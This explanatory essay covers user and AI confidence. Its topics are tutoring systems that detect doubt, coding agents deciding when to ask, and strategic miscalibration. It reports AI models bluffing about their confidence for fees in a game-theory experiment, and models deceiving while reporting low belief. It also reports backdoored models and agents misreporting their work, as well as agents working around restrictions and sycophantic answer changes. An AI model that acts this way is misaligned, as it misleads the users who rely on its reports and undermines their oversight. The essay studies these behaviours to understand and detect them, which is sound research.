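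Using such an estimate was also unusually safe in ITSPOKE. The tutor had the correct answers, so a student's confidence never changed what it said about physics. If it mistook a confident answer for an uncertain one, the student got an unnecessary explanation. By contrast, a coding agent that misjudges a programmer's confidence may edit the wrong function.

An agent could also check instructions more carefully when the user seems unsure of them. In *Recognizing Uncertainty in Speech*, Pon-Barry and Shieber (2011) similarly argue that a tutor should reply differently to someone who is sure but wrong, and probably has a misconception, than to someone who is unsure but right, and may have made a lucky guess. The same distinction would help a coding agent, which should look beyond the login function if the user is only guessing. An explicit "maybe" is often enough to prompt that check, without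 any analysis of the user's state of mind. But the models Parikh tested agreed more readily with suggestions that included "maybe?", so an agent that behaved the same way would approve suggestions it should examine.

A third use is to adjust the model's displayed confidence to the user, as multicalibration did in the card game. The gain there was small even though players stated their confidence directly, so estimating it from their wording would probably have achieved less.

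Guo and colleagues make a similar proposal about how readily a model should change its answer when a user disagrees. They argue that a system for doctors should be open to correction, while one for patients should keep to its answer because patients usually lack the expertise to correct it. This makes sense if the system has reliable information about who is using it. If it relies on what the message says, anyone can mention a physician, and the researchers' own test shows that this makes models more likely to adopt a wrong answer.

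### Noise, bias and flattery

One objection to estimating a user's confidence is that a detector may pick up how someone talks instead of how sure they are. Pon-Barry and Shieber had 20 people fill gaps in sentences about public transport and vocabulary, read each sentence aloud and rate their own certainty from 1 to 5. Five listeners, who couldn't see the question or the options, then rated how certain the speakers sounded. The correlation between the two ratings was only 0.42. The listeners' rating was more than a point above the speaker's own in 41% of the recordings and more than a point below it in 8%. Some people sounded confident even when they were guessing, while others sounded meek when they were sure.

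Speakers had to answer within seconds and read from a script, so the mismatch may be smaller in natural conversation. But a program trained to match the listeners' judgments would also learn their mistakes, and would give less help to the people who hide their doubt best.

Such errors might fall unevenly across groups. Rathi and colleagues found that Japanese speakers use phrases like "I think" more routinely than English speakers, so a detector that counted hedges would underestimate their confidence. The people in the speech recordings and ITSPOKE's 2014 students were all native English speakers, so the experiments can't show how well such detectors work for people with other accents. They also didn't compare dialects.

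The 2014 experiment found that the tutor's effect depended on the student's gender. This is direct evidence about who benefited, but not about who was misread.

| Average learning gain | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored students' states | 38.7% | 54.6% |
| Responded to disengagement | 62.2% | 40.6% |
| Responded to disengagement and doubt | 58.8% | 47.5% |

In the 2007 experiment, by contrast, the help aimed at doubt raised learning only for women. In *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus* (2009), Forbes-Riley and Litman found that men preferred one of the adaptive tutors but did not learn more from it. The researchers suggest studying whether tutors should adapt differently to men and women, but with only 7 to 16 students in each cell of the table, these results are a poor basis for adapting that way. A detector designed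 for Forbes-Riley, Litman and colleagues' *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Evaluation of an Automatic User Disengagement Detector* (2012) used gender as an input when judging whether a student was disengaged, so a man and a woman who sounded the same could get different labels.

Another objection is that tailoring a reply to someone's confidence can lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. The conformity experiments show that this risk is real, since models often changed their answers when users gave only an opinion. Huang and colleagues make a useful distinction between tone, which a model may adapt to the user, and judgement, which it should change only when the facts change.

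Telling a model to follow that rule isn't enough. When Bhalla and Gligorić added "Do not be sycophantic" to the debate questions, Llama 4 Scout became more sycophantic. A longer prompt worked better. It gave ten examples in which the model identified what the user was suggesting and considered what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, before answering. This brought scores close to zero for most of the models, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 contradict very certain users even more (−0.37), and Gemma 3 4B still sided with them (0.37).

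That prompt first has the model work out where the user stands, so noticing a user's opinion can help a model discount it and doesn't have to lead to flattery. A system could likewise keep the user's confidence from influencing its answer. It could form the answer from the evidence first, then use its estimate of the user's confidence to decide how much to explain or check.

### Bluffing and privacy

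A model that can estimate where a user is unsure can also predict where the user is unlikely to object. If the model gains from having its work accepted, it could make its unsupported claims only on topics where the user seems unsure. More accurate estimates would increase this risk. The ITSPOKE experiments can't test for it because the tutor used a fixed set of responses and gained nothing by persuading anyone.

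People may also object to a system estimating their confidence at all. Forbes-Riley and colleagues point out that both self-reports and trained listeners' judgments can be wrong when people mask their feelings. Someone who hides their doubt from a client or a manager presumably doesn't want software to uncover it, let alone store it in a work log.

The tutors' surveys provide little evidence about this because they covered such things as whether the tutor was useful and whether its speech was easy to understand. Students can like a tutor that explains things at the right moment and still dislike having their voices analysed. The gain from profiling can also be tiny, as it was when Sicilia and Alikhani told models about each speaker's background.

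### Asking the user instead

A model could avoid many of these problems by asking users how confident they are. In Pon-Barry and Shieber's experiment, people's ratings of their own certainty, divided into certain and uncertain, matched the correctness of their answers 73% of the time. Asking also helps when someone's voice hides their doubt, provided they are willing to admit it. Their rating can still be badly calibrated, and asking for one may change how people respond, as the film experiments suggested.

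The main drawback of asking is that it interrupts the user, so the agent should ask only when the answer could change what it does next. In the bug example, an agent that thinks there is a 20% chance the bug is in the login function has good reason to ask, because a reply from the code's author could raise that to 75%. If the agent puts the chance at 1%, no reply about confidence would make the login function the better place to start.

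"How do you know?" is often a better question than "How sure are you?" A user might reply that the program hangs only after a second login, which the agent can test instead of guessing how far to trust the user's confidence. This suits what models can already do, at least in one case. With the longer prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely ignored the user's leaning on debate questions but still changed its answers when Bhalla and Gligorić supplied evidence. The user can also see a direct question and decline to answer it.

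## When a coding agent asks and when its user interrupts

Coding agents already stop to ask their users questions, and users interrupt agents that seem to be going wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) counted both kinds of stop during ordinary work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

The researchers compared tasks of different complexity using about 500,000 interactive sessions. To find out why work stopped, they sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn is the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. Claude read the transcripts, rated how complex each task was and grouped the reasons for stopping. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the sessions.

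Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more on complex tasks, but their rate rose more slowly. The study's detailed results show that Claude asked more often than users interrupted it, but give no ratio. People retelling the study often say instead that Claude asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it. That wording appears in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post that seems to copy Anthropic's own summary.

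| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
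| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only some of Claude's stops reflect doubt. An agent that lacks a password has to stop even if it is sure of its plan, and an agent that offers two approaches may strongly prefer one of them. The clearest cases of doubt about what the user meant are the 13% of stops caused by vague requests.

### Interruptions as a sign of doubt

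Users also interrupt for different reasons. In about a third of interruptions, the user supplied context or corrections, which suggests that they doubted the work. But in 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to take over the next step, and may have been satisfied. An agent that treated every interruption as criticism would sometimes abandon a good approach.

The lack of an interruption is even weaker evidence that the user is confident. The users whose coding sessions Baumann and colleagues collected interrupted only 4.5% of turns, compared with the 46% or so where they objected once the agent had finished. So at least nine in ten objections came too late to save any of that turn's work. (These were open-source developers who had chosen to share their logs.)

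In Anthropic's data, more experienced users interrupted Claude more often but also gave it more freedom. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted about 5% of turns, and those with more experience about 9%. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving any individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

Both trends could arise if people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it runs, so they have less need to interrupt. Anthropic favours this explanation but acknowledges that experienced users may also bring harder tasks, which need more correction. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns ran without an interruption,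 and we can't tell from the data how many of those turns someone was watching.

A user in their 750th session knows the tool but may still not know the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at task expertise in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude rated each user's expertise from how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. By this measure, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner.

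Each message from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output, while an expert's message led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. So the people best able to spot a mistake left the agent to do the most between messages. Novices' sessions reached a success that Claude could verify, for example from passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, and everyone else did so 5% to 7% of the time.

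This supports giving more weight to an expert's correction, but the ratings may exaggerate the difference. Claude judged expertise from the whole transcript, so a smooth session may have made its user look more expert.

### Whether Claude asks at the right moments

Claude asks more questions on complex tasks, which Anthropic suggests is a sign that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty". Anthropic adds that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude proposes a plan before acting, may affect how often it asks.

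The caution is justified because an agent that asked at random points, only more often in complex sessions, would produce the same pattern. Claude also rated the complexity, and may have rated some sessions as more complex because they were full of questions. To test the inference, researchers need to know which questions were necessary. They can then measure recall (the share of necessary questions that the agent asked) and precision (the share of its questions that were necessary).

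*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a controlled test with 300 software and database tasks. Each has three to five deliberately added gaps, such as a missing value or two conflicting requirements. The agent couldn't find or guess the answers, but it could ask a simulated person. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also a controlled test, used 419 shorter programming tasks with incomplete requirements and 80 with complete ones.

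| Task and model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Database queries, Claude Opus 4.6 | 61% | 54% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 35% | 26% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 48% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 27% | 52% |
| Short programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 45% |
| Short programs, GPT-5.5 | 15% | 59% |
| Short programs, Claude Code running Qwen3.8-27B | 6% | 21% |

Most of the questions GPT-5.5 asked were useful, but it asked only about one in seven of the questions it needed to. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on database queries than on software, so good timing on one kind of work doesn't guarantee it on another. The models in the puzzle experiment also rarely asked for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous.

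A model can also be unsure and still not ask. In 45% of one class of failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Counting its questions would miss that doubt. Training seems able to change this habit. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for relevant questions and penalised it slightly for irrelevant ones. The model then asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks.

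The effect of poor questions on the finished work varied widely between tests. On the software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 69% of the time with full information and 9% when it had to ask for what was missing. The drop is partly due to the test's design, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass. An agent that found each gap 80% of the time would find all four in a task only about 41% of the time.

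Fang and colleagues, by contrast, raised GPT-5.5's recall from 15% to 37%, but the share of its programs that passed the tests rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. Many of the questions it had missed probably made little difference, perhaps because the model's guesses were usually right.

Questions matter more when the user holds essential details. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs worth at least $4,000 each. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of them when given only the client's first request, 49% when it could also question a simulated client before starting, and 75% when given the full requirements. The agents had instructions to clarify important details, so the test shows how much questions help but not whether agents would ask them unprompted.

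### When a question is worth the interruption

Mirsky and colleagues describe asking as a balance between the cost of interrupting someone and the value of what they might say. As with checking finished work, asking pays when the expected cost of a mistake is greater than the cost of the question:

p × L > c

A coding agent should ask a question if asking takes less time than the agent can expect to lose by proceeding without an answer. Suppose a mistake would waste 40 minutes, and a question that would prevent it takes 5. At a 30% risk of a mistake, the expected loss is 12 minutes, so the agent should ask. If the agent believes the risk is only 5%, it expects to lose 2 minutes and proceeds. But if the risk is really 30%, proceeding wastes 7 more minutes on average than asking would.

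If a question takes 5 minutes and a wrong guess wastes 40, the agent should start asking when its risk of guessing wrong reaches 5/40, or 12.5%. An agent that estimates a 30% risk as 15% is badly calibrated but still asks, so its error wastes no time. An agent that estimates a 5% risk as 30% asks a needless question and wastes 3 minutes on average.

The agent also needs good discrimination, which is the ability to tell risky decisions from safe ones. Suppose one decision in four has a 30% risk and the others about 3%, for an average of 10%. An agent that rates every decision at 10% is perfectly calibrated but never asks, and loses an average of 4 minutes per decision. An agent that could identify the risky decisions would ask only about those, and would lose about 2.25 minutes per decision, including the time spent on questions.

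Under the rule, an agent should also ask sooner when a mistake would do more harm. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch of a code repository. They reworded each instruction to make the target less clear or move the operation to a shared system where mistakes are hard to undo.

The agents asked more often when the target was unclear, though not often enough. When they acted on an instruction that named the exact target, they did what the user intended and nothing more 68% of the time. With the vaguest targets, this rate fell to 9%. But they hardly responded to the stakes, acting in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would be contained and 64.0% when it would spread. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent something specific to ask about, while danger alone does not. Two of the three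 models were small, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, so stronger models may respond more to the stakes.

How often a model asks questions also depends on the software around it. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex program but in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode, another program. The same model can therefore seem more or less uncertain depending on the product, which is another reason not to treat Claude Code's asking rate as a direct measure of Claude's uncertainty.

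A simple way to apply the rule is to set a threshold in the agent's instructions. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tells the agent to rate how much the request leaves open, from 0 to 1, and to ask for clarification if the rating is above the threshold. But a threshold that suits a scratch file is too high for a company's live database. The rating also doesn't measure how likely the agent is to make a serious mistake.

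Fang and colleagues' method comes closer to estimating whether an answer would matter. For each possible question, their system takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two answers lead to different results, but it doesn't estimate how serious a wrong choice would be for the user.

The example assumes that the user knows the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026) treats this as a separate issue and finds that excess questions can waste users' effort without improving the result. If q is the chance that the answer prevents the mistake, the agent should ask when

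p × q × L > c

If the risk of a mistake is 30% and a question has a 40% chance of preventing it, asking saves 4.8 minutes on average but takes 5 minutes. This may often be the case when the user is a novice. The agent would then do better to run a test or explain the choice in terms the user can judge.

### What long runs hide from each side

Most turns in Claude Code are short, with a median of about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling somewhat. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the 99.9th percentile was almost an hour.

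A user who is away for that long can't see the agent choose a file, hesitate or try something twice. They may have only the final report, which can be wrong or incomplete. Tang and colleagues studied episodes where developers objected to an agent's behaviour. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of them, counting only the misreports that someone noticed, and this share grew over the period they studied.

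Coding agents' reports also leave out some of their decisions. Fang and colleagues gave 40 small tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and had a second copy of the model review the changes without seeing the agent's report. The reports and reviews together identified 262 decisions, of which 116 (44%) appeared only in the reviews. Users can't question decisions they don't know about, though some of these may have been too minor to mention.

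The agent loses evidence too. When it asks permission for each action, a refusal shows that the user has doubts. An approval shows much less, because users approve 93% of these prompts, according to an Anthropic figure that Ji and colleagues cite. With full auto-approval, the agent gets neither response and can't tell whether the user is satisfied or away.

Users who leave an agent alone rely on it to stop when it reaches a limit. But in October 2026, Anthropic reported a set of incidents from its evaluations and internal use, in most of which Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

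Asking also takes longer when the user is away. If the user is gone for 30 minutes and the agent sits idle until they return, the 5-minute question takes 35 minutes. A 30% risk of a 40-minute mistake loses only 12 minutes on average, so asking would take more time than it saves. An agent that can work on something else while it waits avoids most of this delay.

But proceeding on a guess can make the answer less useful when it comes. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed information from tasks and supplied it at set points during the work. On short tasks that involved using software tools, agents that were missing part of the goal succeeded 78% of the time when they got it a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Without it they succeeded 40% of the time. (A success here means that at least one of three attempts worked.)

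Late answers were more useful on coding tasks. Agents succeeded 86% of the time when they got the missing goal a tenth of the way through, 71% at nine tenths and 46% when they never got it. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none.

On a set of office tasks where the models could choose when to ask questions, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through. Newer models have since replaced all three.

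Small risks also add up over a long run. Suppose an agent makes ten independent choices, each with a 5% risk of a 40-minute mistake. No single choice justifies a 5-minute question, because the expected loss from each is 2 minutes. But across all ten, the expected loss is 20 minutes, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%. One 5-minute message listing all ten assumptions would be worthwhile if the user could correct the wrong ones.

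The agent usually can't write that list before it starts. On the database tasks, Trinh and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the databases, but only 11% when it couldn't. An agent would do better to explore first, then send the list before doing much work that depends on its guesses.

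## When a model gains by sounding sure

An agent that earns a fee for each task a user hands it may lose that fee by admitting doubt. This gives it a reason for strategic miscalibration, which means reporting a confidence different from its own estimate because the report affects what the listener does. Models often sound too sure without gaining anything by it, and in those cases rescaling their stated confidence or training them to hedge can help. But a model that gains by sounding sure may already have an accurate estimate and not report it.

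### Cheap talk

High confidence is as easy to report as low confidence, and the listener usually can't verify the report. Economists call messages like this cheap talk. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on what the sender says. They found that in every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender reveals only a range that contains the true value. They also showed, under some further assumptions, that messages carry more information when the two sides have more similar goals.

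Suppose an agent's chance of success could be anything from 0% to 100%, with every value equally likely. The user wants to rely on the agent exactly as much as that chance justifies, so a 40% chance calls for a reliance of 40. The agent wants the user's reliance to be 5 points higher. If the user believed exact figures, the agent would inflate them, so the user can't trust them. At most, the agent can credibly tell the user which of three ranges its chance falls in: below about 13%, from 13% to 47%, or above 47%. The user then sets their reliance at the middle of that range. An agent whose chance is 13.3% would like a reliance of 18.3, which is halfway between 6.7 and 30, the middles of the two lower ranges, so it gains nothing by claiming the higher one.

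If the agent wants 10 extra points, at most two ranges survive, below and above 30%. If it wants 25 or more, its messages carry no information at all. (These figures assume that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal.)

### Hiring an agent that may bluff

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, modelled a user who, in each of two rounds, can either do a task or pay an AI agent to do it. Doing the task takes effort but always works, while the agent charges a smaller fee and may fail. The agent learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, so it knows its real chance of success, and then reports high or low confidence.

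Honest agents report what they know, while strategic agents report whatever will earn them the most in fees. Agents also differ in ability, meaning how many tasks are easy for them. The user doesn't know which kind an agent is and sees whether it succeeds only after hiring it.

Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task alone takes effort worth 5, and the agent's fee is 1. A user who does the task alone gains 10 − 5 = 5. A user who hires an agent with a chance p of success gains 10p − 1 on average, which is more than 5 when p is above 60%. Suppose also that the agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, and that half of all tasks are easy.

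If every agent is honest, a high report means a 90% chance of success. Now suppose that half of the agents always claim high confidence. Out of 100 tasks, all 50 easy ones get a high report, and so do 25 of the 50 hard ones. The easy tasks produce 45 successes and the 25 hard ones produce 7.5, for a total of 52.5 out of 75, so a high report now means a 70% chance of success. The user should still hire the agent after a high report, but can no longer avoid the 25 hard tasks that also get one.

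Arghal and colleagues proved that fully honest reporting is not an equilibrium in either round. If the user believed every report, a failure after a high-confidence report would look like bad luck, because even easy tasks fail 10% of the time. A strategic agent could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect. If the user is still willing to hire after a high report, the agent claims high confidence on every task. In the first round, a bluff may cost it the next fee. When the user hires only after a high report, the outcome depends on the agent's reputation:

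- If the agent's reputation would survive a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it values the next fee.
- If a failure would lose the user's trust but a success would keep it, a bluff on a hard task earns one fee and loses the next 70% of the time. The agent bluffs every time if it values the current fee at more than 70% of the next one, and only some of the time otherwise.
- If the user would stop trusting the agent after hiring it, whatever the result, it bluffs every time only if it values the current fee more than the next one.

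Even an agent that cares a lot about the next fee will still bluff sometimes. If it never bluffed, the user would blame every failure on bad luck, and bluffing would again carry no penalty. In the simplest case, the agent bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves the user undecided about hiring it again. The more the user trusts the agent at the start, the more often it can bluff.

An agent might also hide its confidence on an easy task, but this benefits the agent only if the user views a low report at least as favourably as a high one. Let h be the share of agents the user believes are honest. Honest agents report high on every easy task, so at least a share h of easy tasks get a high report. Only strategic agents report high on hard tasks, so at most a share 1 − h of hard tasks get one. A low report can look as good as a high one only if hard tasks get high reports at least as often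 as easy ones, which requires 1 − h ≥ h. The full theorem has a slightly stricter condition, that the user believes fewer than half of agents are honest. Changing the fee or the reward can't remove this condition.

### What a model did in the agent's place

To see whether a language model would behave this way, Arghal and colleagues gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The payoffs were in the same proportions as in the example, but easy tasks succeeded 85% of the time and hard ones 15%. They told the model which kind of task it had, so any false report was a choice rather than a poor estimate. They also varied how honest and able the user thought the agent was, and how much the current fee counted. In total, they tested 100 situations and collected about 4,000 reports.

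The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it had been told it would probably complete. It bluffed at least half the time in 75 of the 100 situations. But in situations where the current fee counted most and a strategic agent should, in theory, always bluff, the model bluffed only 72% of the time.

The model's own forecasts help explain this restraint. Before each report, it had to state the payoff it expected from each choice. These figures implied a 68% chance that the user would hire it after a high report, in situations where the user always would. When its reputation was safe and the next fee was certain, it expected less than half of that fee. A model with a better theory of mind would therefore have bluffed more, which would have hurt the user.

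The researchers then used real multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to estimate its own chance of being right. It answered each question twice, once when simply asked for its confidence and once within the game.

| 1,088 pairs of answers to maths questions | Plain request | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
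| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when confidence was at least 90% | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The overconfidence gap doubled, but nearly two thirds of the increase came from worse answers and the rest from higher confidence. Arghal and colleagues tried shortening the prompt, removing the limit on output length and dropping the instruction to reason, but accuracy still fell. The drop in discrimination, the difference in the model's confidence between right and wrong answers, is better evidence that the incentive affected the reports. That difference was half as large in the game, and 56% of the model's reports were exactly 100%.

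### A motive supplied by the prompt

These experiments show that a model can misstate its confidence for gain, but they don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. The prompt called the model "STRATEGIC", listed its payoffs and told it to maximise them. The user was a formula that applied Bayes' rule, and the maths test had no user. Nobody lost money or caught the model in a lie. Much stronger models are now available and may respond differently.

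The rate of bluffing also depended on the prompt's wording, ranging from 56% to 86% across five versions that described the user's knowledge or goals. In a sixth version, which gave little more than the payoffs, the model often responded as if a dishonest agent always reports the opposite of the truth. Arghal and colleagues excluded this version's results because they considered the behavior a misunderstanding rather than a strategy.

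*From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the evidence needed to call a misleading report strategic. It must show that the model has an objective, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and chooses its output for that reason. The experiment comes close to meeting these conditions inside the game. The prompt supplied the objective, and the stated payoffs showed what the model expected from each report. Leaving out ties, which made up nearly a third of the reports, the model chose the report with the higher expected payoff 95% of the time. In ordinary use, there is no comparable evidence of an objective. Training on people's preferences can reward confident wording, but a model may then sound sure out of habit, without expecting to gain anything.

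People exaggerate their confidence without being told to. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), people competed with a rival to advise a client on which of two urns hid a reward. The advisers saw evidence that the client couldn't see, and on average they claimed more confidence than that evidence justified. They exaggerated most when they had been outperforming their rival but the client had ignored them. This pattern appeared in all four experiments, including two that paid advisers the same whether or not the client chose them. About a third of the advisers tended to do the opposite, sounding surer when the client chose them.

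### What the bluffing costs

Arghal and colleagues measured the harm against what the user would gain from an agent that always reported honestly. They calculated it using the model's measured reports rather than real purchases. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of those gains. Of that loss, 71% would remain even if the user knew how the agent reported and responded to its reports in the best possible way.

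In the earlier example, hiring the agent for an easy task leaves the user 3 better off than doing it themselves, and hiring it for a hard task leaves them 3 worse off. With honest agents, the user gains 150 over 100 tasks. When half of the agents always claim high confidence, the user also pays for 25 hard tasks, and the gain falls to 75. Knowing exactly how many agents bluff doesn't help, because the user still can't tell from a high report which tasks to do themselves. A high report still means a 70% chance of success, so hiring is still the best choice.

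A wary user can recover part of the loss if hard tasks are more common. Suppose only 25 of the 100 tasks are easy. Honest agents would then bring the user a gain of 75. If half the agents bluff, a trusting user also pays for 37.5 hard tasks on average and ends up 37.5 worse off than without the agent. A high report now means only a 54% chance of success, so a wary user stops hiring and breaks even. This saves 37.5, but the other 75, two thirds of the total loss, is still lost because the reports no longer separate easy tasks from hard ones.

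The 71% in the study is the same kind of loss. Together, the figures mean that about 48% of the possible gains were lost to any user, and another 20% were lost only to a trusting user. The share that nobody could recover rose from 59% when the user thought honest agents were rare to 95% when the user thought nearly all agents were honest.

The user's loss also depended on the agent's ability. For able agents, 80% of tasks were easy, and for low-ability agents, only 20% were. If every agent was strategic, a trusting user did better with no agent unless more than 64% of agents were able. The loss was 36% of the possible gains if all of these agents were able, and 562% if all had low ability. The second figure is so high because an honest low-ability agent would have added little, while the user still lost from failures.

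Arghal and colleagues measured reports only in the first round. Their estimates assume that strategic agents always bluff in the second, where about two thirds of the 68% loss occurs. The estimated loss ranged from 68% to 85% across versions of the prompt.

### Confident answers that the model rates as false

Arghal and colleagues had to tell the model its chance of success so they would know when it was bluffing. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) instead asked models how likely each of their answers was to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged. The researchers call these "belief" and "commitment".

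The experiments mainly used three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash. Some prompts told the models to give a false answer. Others put the model in a situation with conflicting motives or outside pressure, without asking for a false answer. Another model, GPT-5-Nano, read the reasoning and answers and judged which were deceptive. Its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators.

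The gap between how sure the models sounded and how much they reported believing their answers was clearest when the researchers told them to lie. On one set of ethical dilemmas, Qwen gave its credible-sounding false answers an average commitment of 0.44 and an average belief of 0.07. When the instructions also demanded maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85 and belief fell slightly, to 0.05. Qwen and GLM also showed a smaller gap when they deceived without being told to.

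Readers never saw either number. When they compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said in 78% of pairs that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment. The answers may also have differed in other ways, such as the quality of their arguments.

A low belief score was a useful warning sign of deception. When the models deceived without being instructed to, it separated deceptive answers from others with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 for Qwen and 0.72 to 0.83 for GLM. Low commitment did worse, at 0.72 to 0.73 for Qwen. The paper also reports a top AUROC of 0.99, but that test included instructed lies, so the belief score may partly have reflected which instructions the model had received.

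Unlike in the Confidence Game, the models gained nothing from these belief reports. If a system used the reports to decide whether to accept an answer, a model might learn to inflate them too. The method also failed on some models that other researchers had trained to answer falsely whenever a harmless trigger, such as a woman's name, appeared. Two of these models reported an average belief of about 0.85 in their false answers. For one of them, the confidence scores were no better than chance at detecting the false answers.

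### Track records and spot checks

A user's most direct protection is to compare an agent's past reports with its results. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) found that confident advisers lost credibility when people learned they had been inaccurate. But when that feedback was unavailable or costly, people trusted confidence.

A short track record may also prove little. In the hiring example, an honest agent fails 10% of the time after reporting high confidence, while an agent that always bluffs fails 40% of the time. Suppose a user thinks the two kinds are equally likely and hires an agent for ten tasks, each after a high report. Based on the results alone, the chance that the agent is honest is 62% after two failures but only 21% after three, so a single additional failure can change which kind seems more likely.

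The user can learn more from how often the agent admits doubt. If half of the tasks are hard for it, an honest agent would report high confidence on all ten tasks in only about one of every 1,000 sets of ten. But the user seldom knows how many tasks a particular agent finds hard, and a very capable honest agent would also sound sure nearly every time. An agent that bluffs on only half of its hard tasks is even harder to identify.

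Caring about its reputation doesn't make an adviser fully honest. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, modelled experts who want others to think they have accurate information. These experts typically don't want to reveal exactly what they know, even though listeners later see the outcome. In equilibrium, they can credibly communicate only part of what they know.

A track record also requires the user to notice failures. In the Confidence Game, the user sees every failure of a task they delegate, but a bug in a real program may stay hidden for months. If bluffs on hard tasks fail 70% of the time and the user notices 30% of those failures, only 21% of bluffs lead to a failure the user notices. An agent would need to value future fees much more for that risk to deter it.

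Spot checks make failures more visible. Checking the least confident answers first makes sense if the agent reports its confidence sincerely, but it gives a strategic agent another reason to hide its doubts. If the agent may be strategic, the user should also check some confident answers at random.

Rewarding people for checking may also help. Doula and colleagues describe a pilot with 180 people in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*. When their system gave people feedback after each item and scored their decisions, people verified more of the AI's recommendations and blindly accepted far fewer wrong ones. The AI didn't adapt its reports to the new rules, so the pilot doesn't show whether checking would make an agent more honest.

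### Asking again in another context

Another approach is to ask for the model's confidence where it has nothing to gain. Arghal and colleagues compared such plain requests with reports inside the game. Asad and colleagues showed models their own answers in a new conversation, without the original instructions or confidence reports. When Qwen and GLM had deceived without being told to, their average belief in the deceptive answers was between 0.16 and 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for answers that were not deceptive. A programmer could similarly paste an agent's patch into a new session and ask how likely it is to work, without saying who wrote it.

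A different number in the new session doesn't prove the model was bluffing, though. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that asking for confidence in the same answer in a different but equivalent way could change the score enough to reverse a decision based on a threshold. According to *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), the tone of a prompt can also raise stated confidence without making it match the model's internal confidence any better.

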